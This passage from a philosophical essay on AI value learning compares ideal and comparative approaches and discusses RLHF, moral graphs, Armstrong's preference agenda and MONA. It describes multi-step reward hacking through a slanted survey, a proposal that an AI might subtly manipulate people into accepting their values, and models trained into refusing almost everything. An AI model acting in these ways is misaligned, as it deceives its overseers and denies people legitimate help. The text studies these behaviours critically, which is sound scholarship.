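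These claims have different consequences for a value learner. If only epistemic priority were at stake, a system could safely learn from comparisons, since people can make them. But if explanatory priority is true, the residents' comparisons reflect how close each option is to an ideal that nobody has identified. The AI might reproduce all their easy comparisons and still get a hard one wrong, because it never learned the ideal they depend on.

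### The second-best objection

Ranking options by their closeness to an ideal requires a measure of closeness, and the obvious measures give bad results. Suppose my favourite drink is gin and tonic, but the bar can't serve it. Rum and tonic shares one ingredient with my favourite, and so does gin and coke. Rum and coke shares none. Counting shared ingredients ranks rum and coke last, yet I may well choose it over the other two because rum goes with coke.

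Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this problem for markets in 1956. If a market cannot meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, meeting more of the other conditions may not make it more efficient. For example, a monopoly that pollutes a river sells less than competing firms would. Breaking it up would make the market more like the textbook ideal, but it could make the river dirtier.

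The same thing happens with justice. In a perfectly just society nobody would wrong anyone else, so it would have no institutions for compensating victims of injustice. If we abolished ours, our society would resemble the ideal more closely in that respect but would plainly be less just, because people would still wrong each other and their victims would go uncompensated.

Pattison finds the same mistake in earlier work on fair machine learning. A company that wants a fair hiring program might remove race, gender and disability from the data, on the grounds that they would make no difference in a just world. This approach, called "fairness through unawareness", copies one feature of a just world into a world that lacks the rest. The program can often infer this information from postcodes, names or employment histories, and go on discriminating. Removing the labels can even make matters worse,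 because the developers can no longer check whether the program treats some groups unfairly.

A defender of the ideal could redescribe it. Perhaps a perfectly just society does have courts and compensation, just as a healthy body has an immune system. Abolishing them would then move us away from the ideal. This seems a sensible description of a society we might try to build, but it is less convincing as a description of perfect justice, since a society in which people sometimes wrong each other and then pay compensation seems less just than one in which they never do.

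A better defence is to compare societies by something that matters in itself, such as how much oppression they contain. We should no more count shared institutions than shared ingredients. A society that keeps its courts has less oppression than one that abolishes them, so it is closer to an ideal society with no oppression, even though the ideal has no courts. This solves the problem in general, because whenever a measure of closeness gives the wrong answer, its defender can look for one that tracks what matters. But the new measure can't simply be "closeness in degree of justice", because that would always give the right answer without explaining anything.

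### The redundancy objection

Once we have a measure that tracks what matters, the ideal seems unnecessary. Suppose a council scores each plan from 0 to 10 on clean air and on short journeys, and counts them equally. The tram plan gets 8 for air and 6 for journeys, and the bus plan gets 5 and 8. The ideal city would get 10 for both.

The tram plan falls short of the ideal by 2 + 4 = 6 points, and the bus plan by 5 + 2 = 7, so the tram is closer. The council would get the same ranking by adding up each plan's scores, which total 14 for the tram and 13 for the bus. The two methods always agree because each plan's shortfall is 20 minus its total, and the 20 cancels out when plans are compared. A councillor could therefore rank the plans without ever having thought about the ideal city.

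A defender of the ideal could choose a more complex measure, such as one that squares each shortfall to give large ones extra weight. The position of the ideal would then affect the calculation. But the natural reason for the extra weight is that very dirty air does far more harm than slightly dirty air, and the council could build that fact into the scores without mentioning a perfect city.

The objection also applies earlier, when someone decides what the ideal is. People presumably choose between pictures of the perfect city by asking which has the cleanest air, the shortest journeys and so on. If they can use these basic values to pick out the ideal, they can also use them to compare the bus plan with the tram plan. In a passage that Pattison quotes, Barrett calls the ideal "a third wheel" in this exercise.

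To escape the objection, a defender of ideal endpoints needs a value for which the best amount lies in the middle. Justice is not a plausible candidate, since a perfectly just society would then have to contain, say, exactly five units of oppression, and four would be worse as well as six. But a value learner has to learn about more than justice, and many ordinary preferences do have a best amount in the middle. A room at 18 degrees may be better than one at 25 because 21 is ideal and 18 is closer to it.

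The ideal does seem to explain the comparison here. I don't want as much warmth as possible, so I can't rank the rooms by warmth alone. But something else, such as comfort, probably explains why 21 degrees is ideal, and we can compare the rooms by how comfortable they are. People also tend to find ideal points by making comparisons. A cook learns how much salt to use by tasting soups that are too bland or too salty. The example gives some support to defenders of ideals in the case of simple tastes, but it doesn't give them a reason to specify an ideal outcome before learning from comparisons.

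The redundancy objection seems to me to succeed against ideal outcomes, at least until someone finds a way to identify and measure them without already using the values we use to rank outcomes. Ideal outcomes can still help us test a method of comparison. If we are confident that a person's race would make no difference to their prospects in a just society, then any method of comparing societies should rank such a society highly. But a terrible society is just as useful for testing the method, which should rank it near the bottom.

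The objection also doesn't carry over easily to idealised judges. Describing an ideal outcome requires knowing a good deal about what is valuable, but we can describe a better judge without knowing what they would decide. A patient who has no idea what the diagnosis will be can still have good reason to expect a better one from a doctor who has read the test results, so consulting the doctor is not redundant. Similarly, the council may know that residents who have read the traffic forecasts would be better judges of the tram, but still have to ask them what they think.

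### Knowing what is better without knowing what is good enough

A purely comparative theory also appears unable to identify when every option is unacceptable. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, distinguishes theories that only compare societies from theories that also draw a line between the just and the unjust. If all three transport plans were terrible, an AI that only compared them would still recommend the least terrible one, but we might want it to tell the council that none is acceptable.

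The line need not be an ideal, just as a pass mark need not be a perfect score, and it may not be necessary at all. The council can add "keep the present network" to the three plans and ask the AI to compare all four options. If the present network ranks first, the council should reject the three plans. In practice, the AI needs to always compare its proposals with doing nothing, asking for help or looking for further options.

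Comparing the plans would not tell the council whether the present network is just. Estlund thinks it is fair to ask what good such knowledge would be if it added nothing practical to the comparisons. Residents might still want to know whether the network is just, because they might want to know whether the council owes them an apology or only a better bus service. But an AI can recommend a plan without settling that question.

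### Pattison's argument from RLHF

Philosophers mostly argue about ideals using imaginary examples, such as societies and drinks, but Pattison thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) provides a real test. He likens the older approach in AI ethics to ideal theory. Early programs followed explicit rules, so it seemed natural to decide what was right and then write it down. Modern language models learn from examples and feedback, and their developers never describe a perfectly just world or a perfectly good answer.

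Pattison points to four features of this work. Raters choose the better of two answers. Developers fix problems as they appear, for example after users get a chatbot to produce hate speech. The developers' policies mostly list things to avoid. The developers also expect to keep revising their methods and rules.

He describes this as climbing out of a pit rather than climbing a mountain. Developers pay red-teamers to think of prompts that might make a model behave terribly, then train the model to handle those prompts better. There are many ways out of a pit, and someone at the bottom doesn't need to know which peak is the highest. The image also helps answer the worry that small improvements will get stuck. His main answer to that worry is that an ideal would need updating as conditions changed, so it would be a poor long-term guide.

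Pattison concludes that these methods have made models much less harmful without any ideal to guide them, and that this counts against the priority of ideals. In the abstract of the *Philosophy & Technology* version, he calls alignment "rare, high-stakes evidence" on the question. He considers the objection that the reward model must have formed an ideal of its own in order to judge new answers, and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, developers have found that a model with too much of this training starts to refuse almost everything, since refusing rarely harms anyone. This suggests that it has learned to avoid harm rather than to match an ideal, because nobody's ideal assistant would refuse almost everything. Second, models give different moral answers in different languages, which would be surprising if the answers came from a single ideal.

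I think Pattison is right that RLHF works without an ideal outcome, but his evidence bears mainly on the weakest of the three priority claims. RLHF shows that people can make useful comparisons without knowing the ideal, which Rawls already accepted. It also shows that developers can make some progress without working out the ideal first, which is evidence against a strong form of methodological priority. It provides little evidence about explanatory priority, because a defender of ideals can say that the raters' easy verdicts are true because of an ideal they have never described, just as people could sort hot water from cold without knowing about molecules. The redundancy objection is a much better answer to that defender than the success of chatbots.

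His definitions also make the result less surprising. He defines ideal theory as any attempt to describe perfect justice before acting, and non-ideal theory as any attempt to act justly that deals directly with present conditions. Almost everything engineers do therefore counts as non-ideal, including methods that rely heavily on fixed standards. If those methods succeed largely because of the standards, their success can't show that comparisons are enough.

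### The written standards behind the comparisons

The raters in RLHF often don't judge answers by their own standards. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, looks at how developers chose and instructed raters in several well-known projects. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was one of the first large language models trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote instructions for the raters and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also compared applicants' judgements with their own, and tended to reject those who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

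The instructions for InstructGPT's comparisons asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave a standard for judging answers without describing the best possible one. The researchers already had this standard before they collected the comparisons, and used the comparisons to apply it to more answers than they could read themselves.

Other methods give the written standard a larger role. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, developers give a model a harmful conversation, such as one in which an assistant has agreed to help with insurance fraud. They then show it a written principle and ask it to criticise and rewrite the assistant's answer. After several rounds, they train the model on the improved answer. An AI also takes over comparing answers for harmfulness, again guided by principles. The first version had 16 principles, which the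 researchers admitted to choosing in an ad hoc way. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" gives a model the relevant parts of the company's safety policy while it works out an answer, and a second model judges the result against the same policy.

Pattison accepts that developers could put an ideal into such a document, but argues that so far they have not. The principles mix prohibitions with broad instructions, and developers revise them by trial and error. He draws another redundancy objection from them, arguing that a company that can list the things it cares about doesn't need an ideal that combines them.

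That is a good argument against ideal outcomes, but it makes RLHF a weaker example of comparison without any standard. Some of the principles also assume an idealised judge. One calls for the response that is as "harmless and ethical as possible" and also wise. To follow it, the AI needs some idea of what a wise and ethical person would write, but the principle does not specify whose idea of wisdom to use. The developers avoided describing the judge by relying on whatever the model learned about wisdom from its training text.

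Some standards come from neither an ideal nor anyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and Carroll (2024) argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. We judge human professionals similarly. We can tell a good pharmacist, who checks prescriptions and keeps customers' secrets, from a bad one without first agreeing on the best possible world. This supports Sen's point about ideal outcomes, but it also requires more than comparison, since people must agree on the norms before using them to compare anything.

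### How much does the success of RLHF prove?

Pattison's argument also depends on how well RLHF has worked. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) question whether feedback from people or AI systems can align models with human values at all, and see both social and technical limits. Pattison himself mentions that models remain inconsistent on moral questions.

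The inconsistency he uses as evidence seems to me to both support and weaken his argument. If a model's moral answers change with the language of the question, it has probably not learned a single ideal, but it has not learned a reliable way to compare answers either. The model that stops answering likewise shows that nobody gave it an ideal, but also that a system can satisfy many comparisons about harm while missing most of what people wanted from it. The developers can correct this by adding comparisons about helpfulness, but only because they already know that a useful assistant has to answer questions.

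RLHF's clearest successes are also easy cases in Sen's sense. Almost everyone agrees that an answer is better without hate speech, just as they agree that a country is better with medical insurance. Pattison thinks RLHF has gone some way beyond the easy cases, but he lists three kinds of task for which an ideal might become useful. An AI might have to plan over periods much longer than anyone can give feedback on. It might have to improve people's lives as well as avoid harming them, and would then need some account of what a good life includes. Or it might have to deal with deep moral conflicts, such as between individual freedom and collective welfare.

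This is a large concession, because ambitious value learning consists mostly of tasks like these. Even for them, Pattison expects ideals to supplement comparisons rather than replace them. Given the redundancy objection, he may have conceded more than he needed to. Someone planning for the next century needs to know what matters and how much, which a description of the best possible century would not supply. In moral conflicts, people need an ideal less than they need a judge whose verdict the opposing sides have reason to accept.

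### What is a comparison evidence of?

Coyne argues that a rater's choice of one answer over another can play three quite different roles, and that developers rarely make clear which one they mean. It is easy to treat the choice as information about human values.

Suppose the council asks 100 people to compare the bus plan with the tram plan, and 60 choose the bus. The 100 people might be staff whose job is to judge plans as the councillors would if they had the time. Coyne calls this "extension", because the staff extend the councillors' judgement to new cases. In that case, the councillors can always overrule the staff, and the 40 who chose the tram have misjudged what the councillors want.

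Alternatively, the 100 people might provide evidence. If the question is which plan will get commuters to work faster, there is a right answer, and the council should look for people who know about traffic. A majority can then be much more reliable than any one of its members. If each person has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if the council wants evidence of what the town thinks, the 40 people in the minority are not mistaken. The finding is the split itself, so an AI that recorded only "the town prefers the bus" would omit the minority's views.

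Finally, the 100 people might have "authority". The council could pick them at random, as courts do with jurors, and agree in advance to respect their decision. Their verdict would then count because of who they are, even if no independent fact made the bus better. Coyne calls a group acting in this way a "mini-legislature". Dismissing members for disagreeing with the councillors would make no sense, because their independence is the reason for asking them.

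InstructGPT is a case of extension. In a separate 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers instead mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They did not select raters for agreement, and hoped that a diverse crowd would judge wisely. Coyne classes this as evidence. "Jury learning", a method from the same year, comes closest to authority. It lets the people who build a system decide which groups should determine its verdicts, and in what proportion, because no verdict on an offensive comment will please everyone.

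Mixing these roles can spoil the data. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably wonder whether this meant harmless in the view of the company, the rater or the community. If raters guess differently, the reward model learns a mixture of all three views. Coyne suggests that this may be one reason why raters so often disagree. A company might also claim that its model reflects the judgement of experts or the public when it has chosen raters who agree with its own staff. Experts or the public would then appear responsible for results they had little say in.

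Coyne recommends choosing who decides according to the type of question. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is a factual matter, so developers should ask people who know. Whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs depends on what a community thinks, so developers should ask a representative sample of it. The company can reasonably decide for itself whether its model sounds cheerful or neutral. Coyne would let representatives of the public decide whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

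Comparisons rest on different things in different cases, and none of these cases requires an ideal outcome. A factual comparison, such as which of two mountains is higher, depends on a fact that raters can get wrong. A comparison of community opinion depends only on what the community currently thinks. When a comparison rests on people's authority, there may be no further standard for it to meet, and the important question is whether they had the right to make it.

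It is less clear that local comparisons can do without an idealised judge on the hardest moral questions. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne thinks evidence is the wrong model and developers should use extension or authority. A defender of CEV could object that if residents would change their minds about the tram after reading the forecasts and talking to people across the river, their current opinions are still evidence of what they would say afterwards, though not always good evidence. The council would then have a reason to send them the forecasts before counting their votes.

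## Designs that improve the judge without fixing the endpoint

If the council sends out the traffic forecasts before people vote, it gets better-informed judges without having to describe a perfect city. Several proposals for value learning try to do the same on a larger scale. Their designers don't want an AI to follow people's first answers, which mistakes, slogans and clever persuasion can distort. They are also wary of asking it to work out what humanity would conclude after thinking for a very long time, as CEV might. They want a judge between these two extremes, but disagree about which one to use.

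### Combining the preferences a person already has

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. He does not think an AI can work out those preferences from behaviour alone. If someone keeps losing at chess, their moves could be those of a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models, the pictures of the world they use to think about what might happen.

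Armstrong's basic unit is the "partial preference", in which a person imagines two situations that differ in only one respect and thinks one is better. Someone might wish to be rich rather than poor, or want to avoid an alley for fear of being mugged. Each partial preference has a weight that records how strongly the person feels. He admits that natural facts alone don't establish that these thoughts are the person's preferences, so the designers have to build in that assumption.

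The AI would turn partial preferences into a utility function in roughly four steps.

1. It collects them. Nobody has many partial preferences in mind at any one moment, so the AI works out how the person would answer a huge number of short questions. The questions can be strange, such as what to do if plants were conscious, but they can't need a long introduction, because a long introduction could talk the person into an answer.
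2. It groups similar preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
3. It adjusts the weights using the person's "meta-preferences", which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous.
4. It adds up the weighted preferences.

If there are several levels of meta-preferences, the AI starts at the top and works down. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reader's response, describes the AI updating its procedure after each level.

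Suppose a resident is comparing the tram plan with the bus plan. She thinks the tram is better for journey times (weight 4) and clean air (weight 1), but worse for taxes (weight 6). The total is 4 + 1 − 6 = −1, so the AI concludes that she prefers the buses. But she also wishes she cared less about money, strongly enough for the AI to cut the weight on taxes to 4. The total is now +1, which favors the tram. If her wish were faint, the AI might only cut the weight to 5.5, and the buses would still win by half a point.

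This procedure improves the judge mainly by removing factual mistakes. If a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the AI records that he wants to be happy and respected. It would steer him away from the relationship if he were wrong about its effects. But the procedure does not make anyone kinder, so a bigot with no wish to be less bigoted will have a bigoted utility function. Armstrong leaves open how to combine different people's functions, though he suggests first removing any wish for others to do badly.

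He wants the result to be "adequate, rather than elegant". Researchers might weigh the same preferences differently and end up with different functions, but he hopes all of them would avoid disaster. The sum includes people's strong general preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, so a plan to prevent all pain by killing everyone would get a terrible score.

This is plausible for disasters that anyone would recognise, but it relies on the AI extending people's preferences correctly. One reader of the agenda wanted there to be positive conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. This looked like a very hard philosophical problem, and the reader doubted that machine learning could solve it. Armstrong agreed that standard methods could not yet do so. Three years later, in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation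 with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he put the problem of extending human concepts to new cases at the very centre of AI alignment.

People might also reject the finished function just because a machine had told them what they really wanted. Armstrong suggests letting them help build it. He also suggests that designers who were confident the function was safe might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. Manipulation would also defeat the purpose of having a human judge, because people whom the AI has talked into agreeing can no longer catch its mistakes.

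Armstrong's ideal is the person as they are now, with their factual errors corrected and their contradictions traded off against one another. This requires neither a picture of the best world nor a judge who has reflected for centuries, but it still produces a complete ranking. Armstrong wants a complete ranking because he expects human values to become fixed before long, and he thinks designing something stable is safer than letting them drift until they settle. His approach gives today's person great authority over the future, and he says that leaving room for moral growth needs more work.

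### Why Armstrong distrusts long reflection

In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong explains why he doesn't let people reflect until they are satisfied, which would give them more authority to change. Many ways of extrapolating values depend on a rule for when to stop. CEV, for example, is meant to stop when the idealised person sees no need for further change. That rule depends only on the final state, not on where the person started or how they got there.

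He fears that a series of sensible steps could therefore lead almost anywhere. People might sink into a drowsy contentment they have no wish to leave. Minds running as software might face such strong competition that they hand one mental function after another to more efficient programs, until nobody is left. In both cases the process stops because no one remains who wants to change anything.

Armstrong illustrates this drift with a game between two greedy players. In one version, both start by naming the number 100. Each is paid the lower of the two numbers in euros, and whoever names the lower one gets two euros extra. The first player drops to 99 and gets 101 euros instead of 100. The second would now get only 99, so she drops to 98 and gets 100. They keep undercutting each other until one names 0 and gets two euros, while the other names 1 and gets nothing. Each move immediately benefits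 the player who makes it, but both end up far worse off than if they had stayed at 100.

His main remedy is to penalise an extrapolation for moving too far from a person's starting values. He would also remove the AI's ability to steer the process, though this helps less because values could still drift at random. He is sceptical of rules such as a ban on the AI coercing people. The designers would have to define coercion, and a very capable AI might be able to change someone's deepest values in a relaxed conversation.

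A penalty for distance needs a way to measure it. One suggestion in the comments on Armstrong's essay was to ask how much a person would lose, by their own standards, if an AI served the new values instead. If *U* stands for the old values and *V* for the new ones, the distance is

*d*(*U*, *V*) = (value to *U* of an AI that maximises *U*) − (value to *U* of an AI that maximises *V*).

Suppose an AI would build a town to suit a resident's present values, and she would give that town 10 points. After a century of reflection, she would want a different town. If she would give the later town 7 points by her present values, the distance is 3. If she would give it −50, the distance is 60, and the AI should be very suspicious of whatever happened during that century.

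Another commenter replied that distant values need not be bad. The commenter valued literature and democracy, but would not mind if their descendants replaced both with something incomprehensible, as long as those descendants were happy and did not suffer much. The suggested measure can allow for this, because people lose little by their own standards when they lose things they don't mind losing.

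It does less well with moral progress. A large penalty would have kept the Americans of 1800 in Yudkowsky's example close to their prejudices about interracial marriage. Armstrong answers that if a destination is good, we should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. That works if we already have some values that favour the change, as abolitionists did, but it offers little help to people whose present values would condemn an improvement outright.

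### Asking people which values are wiser

People can sometimes recognise that someone else has learned something, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to build an alignment method on this ability. They ask participants which values are wiser than which others, and in what circumstances, and call the resulting map a "moral graph". They don't want an AI to adopt the average or most popular values, because this would throw away what a few people have learned from experience.

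The process begins with an interview by a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each participant chooses a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT. For example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. The chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot might ask about choices they have made or a person they admire, and what they or that person paid attention to.

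The chatbot uses the answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making this kind of choice. One card might recommend helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The cards leave out purely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs it to be open and wants to talk intimately there, but a card would include only the intimacy, because it matters for its own sake.

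GPT-4 then writes short stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser. Here "wiser" means that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in a stated context, such as advising someone in distress. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else that matters. Klingefjord and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. If a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that context only.

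Finally, the researchers rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value ranks high if many arrows point to it, and an arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value.

Suppose a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and the interviews produce three values: firm rules, understanding why the boy avoids the work, and independence, which means giving him responsibilities he can handle. Most participants agree that someone who moved from firm rules to understanding became wiser, and most say the same of someone who moved from understanding to independence. Nobody compares firm rules with independence.

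Understanding and independence have one arrow each, so counting arrows would produce a tie. In a simplified PageRank, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total along its arrow.

- Firm rules: 1 point
- Understanding: 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85 points
- Independence: 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57 points

Independence comes first because people judged it wiser than understanding, which had already been judged wiser than firm rules. In effect, the people who preferred understanding to firm rules also helped independence win, although nobody asked them about it. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption that these judgments carry over seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research. If another majority had judged firm rules wiser than independence, the arrows would form a circle and the three values would tie. The method cannot resolve such conflicts, so the researchers suggest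 that developers could take a vote or build different models for different people.

### What happened when 500 Americans tried it

Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose the question about abortion, the question about homework, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% produced a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

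About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought their value was in a fair position. The paper's abstract describes this as 89% finding the whole graph fair, but participants were asked only about the position of their own value. Similar groups tried an alternative method, in which people write and vote on statements about how an AI should behave. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy.

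The most interesting result is that the process gave extra influence to people with relevant experience without anyone choosing them as experts. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22% of them, or about 13. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking, but it slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. Giving experienced people more influence in this way would be a major advantage if it happened regularly, but so far the evidence comes from one value and one question.

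Researchers also tested whether values collected for one question would be useful for others. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the cards from the others. This suggests people do not see the cards as tied to a single question. But the researchers had selected cards similar in theme to the participant's own value, which made cards from the other scenarios more likely to seem relevant. Some cards may also have been general enough to suit almost any request for advice.

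The stories seem to be the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant might approve of the change because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this problem and hope to use real people's stories in future. Researchers could also write equally persuasive stories for a change and for its reverse, and show them to different people. If majorities approved of both the move from firm rules to understanding and the move back, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

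The trial also stopped before the researchers trained a model on the graph. It shows that people thought the process was fair, but not whether they would like such a model's answers.

A moral graph doesn't specify a final state, and its designers hope it can keep growing. Even a superintelligent AI could suggest new values and explain why they are improvements, and people would only have to check the explanations. The designers prefer the graph to CEV because people can inspect it and trace each value to the participants who supplied it. They admit that it may give poor guidance in situations wildly different from any humans have faced.

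The method assumes that moral learning has a direction which ordinary people can recognise, and that the values worth recording are those that someone considers part of living well. A religious participant might object to the second assumption. If she begins by saying that the Bible forbids abortion and ends with a card about consulting trusted mentors, the interviewer may have found the value behind her rule, or may have replaced a command with something more acceptable to people who don't share her faith. The researchers found that participants who began with ideological statements felt just as well represented by their recorded values as everyone else. That is some evidence against the objection, although people may not notice when a friendly interviewer has led them to a different value.

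### Why someone prefers something

Three of the moral graph's designers later joined a much larger group to apply the same approach to companies, markets and governments. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI can do exactly what its owners want and still harm people if the owners have chosen their goals badly. For example, a social media user might want meaningful connection. The platform measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue, which doesn't show whether a user has made a friend or just can't stop scrolling.

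Edelman and colleagues think preferences have a similar defect, because they don't record why someone prefers one thing to another. A person who puts their career ahead of their relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. Economists and philosophers have tried to fix this by asking what people would prefer if they had full information and were free from influences such as addiction. But someone has to decide what counts as full information and which influences to remove, and the preferences don't determine the answer. CEV has this problem, and so does the council when it decides which forecasts to send out.

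They also point out that an AI can only ask about a tiny fraction of the infinitely many pairs of alternatives. To learn whether someone values integrity, it might ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind or keeping a promise would be costly, but it could not pick those cases without already having some idea of what integrity is. This is a good objection to the view that comparisons need no theory, but it does not show that they need an ideal outcome. A doctor has to know some medicine to ask a patient useful questions, but doesn't need a description of perfect health.

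As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which set out what kind of thing a value is and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences without determining what they say. One way to build such a model is to accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each should come first. The moral graph is their main example.

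This approach would let an AI distinguish moral progress from a mere change in taste. In a record of preferences alone, the rejection of slavery looks like any other change in what people want. But people can defend that rejection with general principles, such as the equal dignity of everyone, and a thick model could record those principles. However, people can usually find reasons for harmful changes too. Each player in Armstrong's game had a good reason for every move. A model that checks one improvement at a time would also need a way to assess where the whole series had led.

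The proposal's most ambitious use is in government. Suppose a company's AI obtains permits for a building project so quickly that it displaces thousands of people before they can object. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the public could have its own AI representatives, which would use something like a moral graph to negotiate on people's behalf. Such a representative would have to extrapolate from values people had stated to a question nobody had asked them. This brings the design closer to CEV, because an AI's prediction of people's judgement replaces the judgement itself. The extrapolations would be shorter than CEV's, and the AI would have to give reasons that people could examine, though in a fast negotiation they might only be able to do so afterwards.

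Edelman and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They also ask whether a moral graph can represent populations larger and more varied than the 500 Americans in the trial. They say thick models are still mostly theoretical.

Edelman and colleagues rely on a modest version of the idealised judge. They want to separate changes that a person would endorse after reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. They don't say where reflection should end, but they still need a standard for good reflection at each step.

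### Putting the foresight in the overseer

Designers might also have a judge evaluate each of an AI's actions, without trying to write down anyone's values in advance. Christiano proposed a version of this called "approval-directed agents", which choose the actions an overseer would approve of most. *MONA* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning.

It is meant to prevent a kind of cheating called multi-step reward hacking. The program that drove in circles in CoastRunners collected its points where the researchers could see it, but a more capable AI might set up its cheating many steps ahead, in ways that nobody would notice.

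Suppose an AI runs the council's public consultation. It writes a survey, recommends a plan, and then gets points for how satisfied the residents say they are. An honest survey will earn it 6 points, while a slanted one that persuades residents they wanted the recommended plan all along will earn it 9. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the survey with the points that come later, so the AI learns to slant it.

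MONA makes the training short-sighted. The AI gets a reward for each step based only on that step's immediate result and on the overseer's approval:

*r* = *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. Neither survey produces an immediate reward. The overseer reads both and gives the honest one 5 points and the slanted one 1, so the AI learns to write honest surveys. The 9 points that the slanted survey would have earned later don't affect this learning, so the AI has no reason to learn tricks whose benefits the overseer can't see.

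The AI can still act with the future in mind, because the overseer rewards steps that look likely to help later. This foresight comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from the AI discovering for itself what leads to a high score. The overseer only has to say which of the available steps looks more promising, without describing the best possible consultation.

This protection can also steer the AI away from good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose an unfamiliar kind of survey is completely honest and would earn 8 points at the end, but the overseer doesn't see the point of it and gives it 3. Ordinary training could discover that this survey works better than the usual honest one, but an AI trained with MONA would learn to avoid it. That is a serious limitation for ambitious value learning, which is supposed to find good steps that people would never have thought of.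 It matters less if overseers can recognise a good idea once the AI has explained it, just as participants in the moral graph trial could approve of values they had not suggested.

An AI might also fool the overseer by writing a slanted survey that looks honest, and get full approval for it. *MONA* accepts this risk because single-step cheating should be easier to deal with than a trick spread over many steps. The people checking the AI can examine one survey without having to work out how it fits into a hidden plan.

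An AI trained this way has no fixed endpoint, but its overseer still needs some standard for telling a promising future from a bad one. The overseer could use a moral graph or one of Armstrong's utility functions, but would then take on its assumptions. The training works the same way whoever the overseer is, so it can't settle whose judgement should count. For example, if the council made the tram company the overseer, the AI would learn to write surveys that the tram company liked.

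## How pairwise judgements add up to a ranking, and when they do not

Whoever oversees the council's AI can judge only a small share of the possible plans. Ten plans make 45 pairs, and a thousand make almost half a million. The AI therefore has to predict the remaining comparisons from the ones people have made. If it can do that reliably, it can rank every plan without anyone describing the perfect city.

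### Turning comparisons into scores

Engineers who fit reward models often use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every option a score, *u*, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring option *i* to option *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

*P*(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)))

Here exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option ahead by 1 wins about 73% of the time, one ahead by 2 wins 88%, and one ahead by 3 wins 95%.

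Suppose the council has four versions of the tram plan, A, B, C and D, each slightly cheaper and slower than the one before. Residents compare only neighbouring versions, and each version beats the next one 73% of the time. Neighbouring scores must then differ by 1, so if D scores 0, C scores 1, B scores 2 and A scores 3. From the gap of 3 between A and D, the model predicts that A would beat D about 95% of the time, although nobody has compared the two or pictured a perfect tram line.

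The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If the AI added 100 to every score, all its predictions would stay the same. A score of 3 therefore means only that a plan is 3 points ahead of whichever plan the AI set at 0, not that the plan is good. This is another reason to include the present network among the options, since the AI can then at least identify which plans would improve on it.

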